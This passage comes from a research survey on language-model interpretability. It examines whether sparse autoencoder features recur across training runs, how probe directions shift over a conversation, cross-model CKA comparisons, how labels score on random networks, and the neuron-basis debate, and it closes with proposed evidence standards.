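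In a GPT-2 with random weights, the same procedure found a much smaller share of stable features. This is good evidence that the recurring features depend on what the model learned, and that the autoencoder would not produce them from just any input.

However, the amount of instability depends on the type of autoencoder and how long it is trained. Both studies found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK autoencoders. In GPT-2, a TopK autoencoder with 80 active features and a JumpReLU autoencoder with 93 both explained 90% of the variance, but 12% of the TopK features were unstable, compared with 4% for JumpReLU. With more training, the unstable share for TopK fell but leveled off at about 8%.

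### Dictionaries from different data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. For one TopK variant, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. Reconstruction came close to that of the full-data version with much less data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

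A looser measure looks better. Even with 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 67% of features. But this may partly reflect a shared starting point. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two of them the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be a remarkable coincidence unless the runs began from the same random weights. One of these pairs has an alignment below 0.2, and its two features have different descriptions. (Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from the same seed.)

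The main evidence on the other side comes from Peng and colleagues, who found that about 70% of the features in small dictionaries recur in all the larger ones. Their theorem guarantees much less than they observed. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features it guarantees grows only as the cube root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 features, that is about 50, times an unknown constant. The observed agreement is encouraging, but the theory doesn't yet explain most of it.

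Peng and colleagues also found a case where a feature seemed unstable because the sparsity limit was too tight. As their dictionaries grew, the feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate, apparently because it split into features for longer prefixes, but its accuracy recovered in the largest dictionaries. The drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest.

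### Why two runs can settle on different answers

Ghosh and colleagues list conditions under which more data would make two dictionaries agree, including that every best solution contains the same features and that training gets close to a best solution. These two conditions are doubtful in practice. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that both can fail even if activations are sums of sparse concepts.

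The first condition fails because reconstruction error only measures whether the learned directions add up to the right activation. If the code allows more active entries than the concepts need, several wrong directions can add up to each true one. Tang and colleagues give an example with four true directions in which a dictionary reaches almost zero error although none of its directions matches a true one. Peng and colleagues' proof that the dictionary is unique still holds, because it also requires the code to be about as sparse as the true one.

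The example for the second condition has only two concepts, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary with two features. The first feature responds with a strength of 1 to both concepts and has the decoder direction (½, ½), while the second never responds. The dictionary reconstructs each concept as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½, so the total error is 1. A correct dictionary would have no error. But changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the total, because any reduction in one concept's error raises the other's by at least as much. The second feature could remove the error, but it receives no training signal because it is never active.

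Tang and colleagues prove that such spurious solutions exist for a wide range of ways of lumping concepts together, but they don't show how often training ends in one. On their synthetic benchmark, which has 1,000 true concepts in 768 dimensions, TopK autoencoders recovered 85% of the concepts with a cosine above 0.95. Two runs on that benchmark would therefore find mostly the same concepts, whereas agreement on real activations is only 30–42%. Either real activations aren't simple sums of concepts like the benchmark's, or they contain far more concepts than the dictionaries can hold.

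The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some features to known directions during training. It raised recovery of the other concepts to 88%. On a real model, anchoring should also make runs agree more, but part of that agreement would come from the directions the analyst supplied.

### Different pieces of the same region

The geometry could be stable even if two dictionaries differ feature by feature, because both may describe the same shape. If autoencoders use many features to cover a curved concept piece by piece, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, two runs may divide the same shape at different points.

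Rotation between runs doesn't explain the mismatches for a circle. Four evenly spaced features are 90 degrees apart, so every direction in the plane lies within 45 degrees of one of them, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. If a second run rotated its four features by any angle, each would still have a match at the 0.7 threshold. In three dimensions, with six features along the positive and negative axes, a diagonal direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with the nearest feature. So rotation can explain the mismatches only if the shapes span at least three dimensions, or if the runs cover a plane with too few features or mix it with something else.

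Comparing subspaces instead of features is one way to test the reply. Gerasimov and colleagues found the directions along which one run's unstable features vary most. These directions accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from each feature's direction worked about equally well on other runs.

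The researchers reproduced the effect in synthetic data with 80 independent concepts and 20 that share a single plane. The autoencoders found the independent concepts in nearly every run. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane matched across runs more closely than expected by chance.

This broadly supports the reply, but the shared region in GPT-2 is very large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features effectively use 59–65% of the available dimensions, or 450 to 500 out of 768. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any unrelated direction. The analysis also pools all the unstable features, so it doesn't show that two runs tile the same temperature curve. A better test would collect each run's features for one concept and compare the subspaces they span with those for other concepts. It would then check whether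 the features from each run can rebuild the same held-out activations.

### Adding an adjective

Even within a single dictionary, the features active for the same object may change with the wording. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If features worked like a list of properties, adding "yellow" would activate new features without turning off any of the original ones, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

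They built 200 such series with up to five adjectives each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features that were active on the bare noun switched off, and the share rose as they added adjectives. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. (A TopK autoencoder that always uses its full quota couldn't pass this test, because any new feature has to displace an old one.)

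Many of the lost features were still available elsewhere. In the middle layers, about 60% had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had faded to near zero at the noun, and few had been pushed strongly negative. The researchers doubt that more specific features simply replaced general ones, because autoencoders designed to prevent this showed similar losses.

The lost features may not concern the noun's meaning. The activation at "shovel" also depends on the surrounding words, and a feature for "the word directly after *a*" ought to switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The measure also counts a barely active feature as much as a strong one. Testing a word that adds almost no meaning, as in "This is a certain shovel", would show how much of the change comes from the wording alone. Without that test, the result is strong evidence against reading the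 active features as a fixed list of properties, but weaker evidence that the representation of the concept itself has changed.

### Directions during a conversation

In a long conversation, a concept direction can stay fixed while the model's representations of statements move from one end of it to the other. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer, and trained a probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. The training data included a prompt telling the model to give the opposite of the true answer, so the probe couldn't succeed just by tracking what the model would say.

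If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the separation between factual answers $a^+$ and non-factual answers $a^-$ is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right].$$

If a question's factual answer scores 3 and its other answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3.

The researchers then replayed conversations that the model had not produced. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in another, an AI makes increasingly strange claims about chakras. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts only fell from 99% to 95%.

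In a scripted argument between two AIs, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was, but science-fiction stories had little effect on it. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role it is playing, which fits both results.

The direction seems fairly stable, since it still separates true from false on general questions. But the positions of particular statements along it changed, so "factuality" may be the wrong name for what it measures. "What the current speaker would assert" fits the role-play results better, although it doesn't explain why general facts hardly move. A label that fits the direction in short prompts can be wrong in long ones.

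Steering can fail in the same way. In some cases, the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The flips were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models could miss the problem. The experiments covered only a small number of conversations and didn't show that the model uses the probe's direction to choose its answers.

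### How to compare two models

Two models may have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their directions one by one, but they can compare tables of similarities. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares these tables for 23 models from six families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and Pythia) with about 0.4 to 32 billion parameters.

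For $n$ words, each model gives an $n \times n$ table of dot products between their activations, $K$ for one model and $L$ for the other. Rotating either space leaves its table unchanged. The measure of agreement is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{H(K, L)}{\sqrt{H(K, K)\, H(L, L)}}.$$

It works much like a correlation between the two tables. Let $k_i$ be the sum of word $i$'s dot products with all the other words in the first model, and $l_i$ the same sum in the second. Apart from a constant factor that cancels in the ratio, the numerator is

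$$\sum_{i \neq j} K_{ij} L_{ij} \; - \; \frac{2}{n-2} \sum_i k_i\, l_i \; + \; \frac{\sum_i k_i \, \sum_i l_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

The first term multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the products. The other two terms correct for the average similarity of each word to the rest.

The simpler, uncorrected version of CKA can badly overstate similarity. For two unrelated clouds of $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions, it is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.80 for 1,000 words and 4,096 dimensions. The version above is close to zero in that case.

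Hu and colleagues then calibrate the score with a method from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the words in one model 200 times, recompute the score each time, and take a high percentile of the results as a threshold $\gamma$. The calibrated score is

$$\frac{\text{CKA} - \gamma}{1 - \gamma},$$

or zero if CKA is below the threshold. With a CKA of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, it is 0.67. This rules out agreement by chance, but not agreement for uninteresting reasons. Any two models that both separate animals from cities would beat the shuffled tables.

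### How context moves concepts in 23 models

Hu and colleagues first compared how concepts are arranged in different models. At the same relative depth, similarity, measured by CKA, was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers. Scrambling the match between words and contexts lowered the similarity, and each model was less similar to older word vectors than to other language models. So the shared arrangement isn't just the one that word2vec and GloVe learn from word co-occurrence.

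They then studied how context shifts a concept's activation. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: *w*", and in five others about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one.

The researchers report that no single direction dominates these displacements. In the four models they plot, the first principal component accounts for only 7–15% of the variance. However, by their other measure, a typical displacement points only 38 to 50 degrees away from the average one, while random directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees away. The average direction therefore accounts for roughly 40–60% of a typical displacement's squared length. The two results are compatible only if the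 component analysis subtracted the average first, as PCA normally does. So each sentence shifts all the words partly in the same direction, and the rest of the movement, which differs from word to word, has no dominant direction.

Those differences are modestly related to meaning. Context changed the direction of movement less for concrete words than for abstract ones (rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and it moved words with many close neighbours a shorter distance (−0.22 to −0.32).

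The most direct test of shared structure predicts how a word will move in one model from how it moves in another. Suppose "cat" is the held-out word, and in the source model its displacement has a cosine of 0.9 with that of "dog" and 0.1 with that of "car". If "dog" moves by (1, 0) in the target model and "car" by (0, 1), the prediction for "cat" is the weighted average, (0.9, 0.1). The general formula is

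$$\hat\phi_{\text{target}}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\, \phi_{\text{target}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|},$$

where $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of $w$ and $w_j$ in the source model.

Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the source and three models of similar size, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, as targets. They used weights from 80% of the words to predict the other 20%. The predictions matched the size of the real displacements, and their direction after subtracting the average, clearly better than predictions from shuffled weights or random vectors, which scored close to zero.

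This is good evidence that the models share more than a single displacement common to all words. But shuffling the weights also removes information about which words are similar. If both models place "cat" near "dog" in the neutral sentence, and nearby words have similar displacements, the method would work even if the two models' displacements had nothing else in common. Computing the weights from the neutral activations instead would show how much the displacements add.

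### Whether better models agree more

Hu and colleagues also compared each model's displacements with those of Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the highest score on the knowledge test MMLU. Agreement rose with a model's MMLU score (correlation 0.78) and only weakly with its size (0.31). Only 16 models had MMLU scores, and they aren't independent. Five belong to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, and three others are compressed versions of a fourth model. The researchers acknowledge that similar training data could explain part of the trend.

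Researchers debate the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, the idea that models converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Gröger and colleagues tested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Earlier work had reported the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs that could score highly. That work had also used similarity measures that rise with a model's width.

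After calibration for both problems, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure of shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend toward convergence, so whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question. One possible reason is that the calibration formula lowers scores more when the threshold from shuffling is higher. If two pairs of models both have a best match of 0.5, but their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4, their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.17.

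Hu and colleagues largely avoid this dispute because they matched layers by depth instead of searching for the best pair. But their models differ in data, size and architecture, so their study can't show how much retraining a single model from new random weights would change it. Shi and colleagues study retraining in thousands of runs of simplified theoretical models and find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement recur reliably.

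### The least that a claim of stable geometry needs

A claim that semantic geometry is stable would need at least the following evidence.

1. Researchers state in advance what should stay the same, what they will vary and which transformations they allow. If the claim is about axes that people can read, single features have to recur. Matching distances aren't enough, as the mouse, elephant and lorry show.
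2. They repeat the analysis from independent starting weights and on different data. For a claim about what training produces, they also retrain the model itself.
3. The agreement beats shuffled labels, an untrained network and ordinary word vectors. Beating only the first would leave open whether the structure comes from the architecture or from simple word statistics.
4. It holds for new words and reworded prompts, and in at least one long context that changes the model's answers.
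5. If the claim is that models use the structure, the same intervention has the same effect in each run and context.

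## Whether the parts have meanings people can state and test

A pattern can recur in every training run even if no one can say what it stands for. Researchers also call a dimension, feature or neuron "interpretable" by at least four very different standards.

| Standard | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Naming | People can say what its strongest examples have in common |
| Prediction | The name predicts when it is active on new text |
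| Intervention | The name predicts how the output changes when someone changes it |
| Completeness | The named parts together account for the behaviour |

The labels for GPT-3.5's 66 object dimensions met only the naming standard, since people wrote them after looking at the top 12 objects. The account of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to meeting all four standards, but it covers only one narrow behaviour.

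### When a name fits only the strongest examples

Suppose the 100 passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention cheese, so researchers label it "cheese". The feature is then active in 2,000 of a million new passages. Only 150 of those mention cheese, and the rest are about French towns, wine or ripe fruit. Another 150 passages mention cheese without activating the feature. The label therefore fits only 7.5% of the new passages that activate the feature, and the feature is active in only half of those that mention cheese.

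A test on new text would expose this. Someone using the label to sort 50 random passages that activate the feature from 50 that don't will recognise about four of the active passages and nearly all of the inactive ones. Their accuracy will be 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. But if the tester takes the active passages from the top 100, accuracy will be close to 100%.

Something similar has happened with real features. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked for this problem by rescoring labels on only randomly selected fragments.

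If a feature is rarely active, testing its label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages understates how many positive predictions would be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its label are correct for 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. The label's accuracy on the balanced test is 95%. In a million ordinary passages, though, 950 active passages and 49,950 inactive ones would be predicted to be active, so fewer than 2% of the positive predictions would be right.

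Researchers leave most labelling to language models because there are so many features. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 at about $1,300, and found the explanations similar to those people write. But a low score for an explanation could mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the language model described it badly, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

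*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the prediction standard exact by treating a concept as a set of examples. A feature detects a concept if it is active on every example of it. This is a weak requirement, because a feature that is always active detects every concept. A feature separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else.

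Whether features can separate a concept from other examples depends on how a layer arranges those examples. Zhang and colleagues consider groups of features that each respond on one side of a flat boundary, and count a group as active when all its members are. Such a group can separate a concept only if no other example lies in the smallest convex region around the concept's examples. If −10, 15 and 40 °C lie on a straight line, no group can separate "extreme temperatures" from mild ones, because 15 lies between the two extremes. If the three points lie on an arc instead, one flat boundary can separate both extremes from 15. A concept that people find simple may therefore have a clean feature in one layer but not in another.

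### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores reflect anything a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features. It then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a text activate the feature.

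Trained and random networks had very similar scores in the larger models, but the trained networks did better in the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeated tokens no longer shared an embedding. Scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. The word "span" always enters a normal network with the same embedding, and random layers don't erase it. If the inputs are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with a sparse list $z$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

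$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse list and new directions. Heap and colleagues also found in small experiments that a random feed-forward network can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

A good label score therefore shows that the label fits the feature, but not that training produced the feature or that the model computes anything with it. For example, "active on the word *span*" can accurately describe a feature in both a trained network and an untrained one.

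Defenders of SAEs reply with much the same point. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter argues that random networks yield mostly features for single tokens, which are the easiest to label. The discussion also quotes Anthropic's (2023) description of a check on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features responded to one token, such as "file" or "nature". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

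Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose with depth in trained models but stayed lower in random ones, whose features did not become more complex in later layers.

The defenders are probably right that the features of trained and random models differ, but average label scores can't show this, because trained models also have many simple features. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found in *Tokenized SAEs* that many features in one public set of SAEs mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. A fairer comparison would match trained and random features by entropy and compare the label scores of those that respond to many different tokens.

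### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Using SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, they fixed either the decoder's directions or the encoder's vectors at random values and trained the rest.

| | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
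| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, about 160 active features) | 85% | 58% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept (BatchTopK, about 225 active) | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Score for editing one fact about a subject while preserving others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The concept test is a poor measure of learning. Guessing scores 50%, and a random encoder scores only five points below a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this small gap to the tens of thousands of features available, some of which will match a concept by chance.

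The most striking results come from a third version, which lets the decoder directions move a limited distance from their random starting points. It explained 79% of the variance, reached a label accuracy of 0.88 against 0.90 for full training, and sometimes beat the fully trained SAE at editing. But this version isn't very random, because each direction only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point and can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees. After a turn of that size, training has set the direction of 36% of its squared length.

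The label result is also less surprising than it looks, because labels describe what activates a feature. The encoder determines this, and it was free to learn. With the random encoder, which is the relevant control for labels, only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7. The test therefore distinguishes learned activity from random activity, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the decoder directions are right.

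Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The test is hard because, by the compressed-sensing estimate from the toy networks, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about $20 \ln 160 \approx 101$ dimensions, times a constant. But a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so recovery is possible.

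The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin supports this criticism with an audit of SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. Two of its measures were unfit for use, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Researchers can avoid a learned dictionary by studying the model's own neurons, the units inside its feed-forward networks. In its 2023 study, Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Several groups challenged that view in 2026.

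In models such as Llama and Qwen, a neuron multiplies two readings of the activation $x$:

$$a = g(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x).$$

The function $g$ is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, which closes the gate. The neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $a$ depends on the text and $w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed. Since $a$ can be negative, the neuron can also add a vector in the direction opposite to $w_{\text{out}}$, so researchers often study its positive and negative "poles" separately.

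A neuron can have a simple effect even when the texts that activate it seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to another about John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". The automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

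In this study, part of an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens. Pierucci and colleagues describe this method as finding patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this measure, the John neuron contributes only one concept, even though its inputs are unrelated. The J-lens may also miss contributions that no word expresses, because it interprets vectors as words.

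### The claim that most neurons have one job

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. This estimate counts neuron poles by their jobs, while Shone and Dunlap's 1% counts occasions on which a neuron adds two concepts at once, so the two are not equivalent.

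The essay attributes most apparent confusion in neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. This explanation can be tested on other images, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

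The number of neurons with a single theme depends on what counts as one theme, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor can call this one theme with offshoots or several themes, and including weaker activations increases the number of related themes. With enough imagination, people might also find a theme in an arbitrary set of examples. Giving the same auditors mixed examples from two randomly chosen neurons would show how often they find one theme where there are two.

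Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to mix several meanings.

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the two figures in the much-quoted rise from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to 90% are not comparable. The earlier figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. But the standard has also changed. The 2023 method scored an explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations, whereas having one main meaning is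 closer to the naming standard.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test how well descriptions of neurons predict their activations. Their methods include detection and simulating activations, with random directions as a baseline. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron that also occasionally responds to tornadoes, which a list of its top examples would probably miss.

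In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, strongest examples and output words, then used them without further training to steer models and detect harmful text. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions are therefore useful for predicting the effects of these selected neurons, but the results don't show how often a random neuron's description would predict its effects.

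A description of what activates a neuron or SAE feature is often a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

Neurons with clear meanings would help people understand models, but they wouldn't settle how the residual stream is organised. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which people often confuse. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, while superposition concerns how a whole layer stores its concepts.

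GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each writes a fixed vector into a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so there are 192 neurons for every dimension. At most 1,600 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another. So even if every neuron had one clear meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap heavily, or many would have to repeat one another. Attention heads also write into this space.

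A concept can also be represented by several neurons together, rather than by one of its own. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that the days of the week share a core set of neurons, and that other neurons, exclusive to particular days, distinguish them. In the residual stream, Tuesday is then a sum of several neurons' vectors, so its distance from Wednesday depends on all of them. Even someone who knew what each neuron does would still have to compute whether the seven days form a circle.

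The neuron studies offer good evidence of sparse computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. This sparsity doesn't come from a penalty imposed by an analyst, and neither does that of the 28 neurons Llama uses for addition. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that directions in the residual stream have fairly stable meanings from layer to layer. Neither result shows that concepts occupy few dimensions of the residual stream.

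### Distinctions without a name

A feature can also fail every labelling test because it tracks something real for which people have no concept. Many such features are possible, since a feature could split forty kitchen objects into those that activate it and those that don't in $2^{40}$ ways (about 1.1 trillion), and very few of these groups have an English name.

Pierucci and colleagues argue more generally that an idealised model could have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. This doesn't show that trained models use any of the properties people can't describe, which they treat as an empirical question. Training on human text should favour distinctions that matter to people, though it could produce others too.

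Lacking a word for something is much less serious than lacking the concept. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can easily understand the difference. One of Cammarata's neurons, described in an essay thezvi quotes, tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. That can be stated in a sentence even though no single word covers it. Zhang and colleagues treat any set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept. On this view, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people already have.

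Anyone could use this possibility to defend a meaningless feature by saying that its meaning is beyond us. To address this, Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers could show that a feature they can't name recurs, say in advance which measurements identify it, and test what happens when they change it. They could also test whether people can learn from examples to sort new ones correctly without stating a rule. A feature that passed these tests would be a real part of the model even if no one could say what it meant.

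### What a claim of readable geometry would need

Researchers should fix a part's name before testing it. The name should predict the part's activity on new text that covers the whole range of activation and includes passages that do and don't activate the part in their natural proportions. If the claim is about a dimension, the name should also predict the order of new items along it. For example, a dimension called "size" should put a mouse before an elephant, even if researchers used neither animal to choose the name.

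The predictions then have to beat two controls: features from an untrained network that respond to a similar variety of tokens, and random directions in the trained network. Researchers should report results for a random sample of features or dimensions, including those they couldn't name, because hand-picked examples can't show what share of the model is interpretable.

A dimension's name should predict what an intervention on it will change and what will stay the same. For example, moving an animal's activation along a "size" dimension should change the model's answers about the animal's size but not about its diet.

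Completeness is the hardest standard to meet. Researchers would have to keep only the named parts, replace everything else with average or resampled values, and show that the model still behaves the same way on new inputs. Even this test could miss dangerous combinations of parts that are each easy to understand alone. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture.

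Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand whole models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey mainly cites the urgency of monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, so the shift isn't evidence that a complete account of a model is impossible. A complete account of the model's answers in one domain, such as kitchen objects, would be enough for a claim about that domain.
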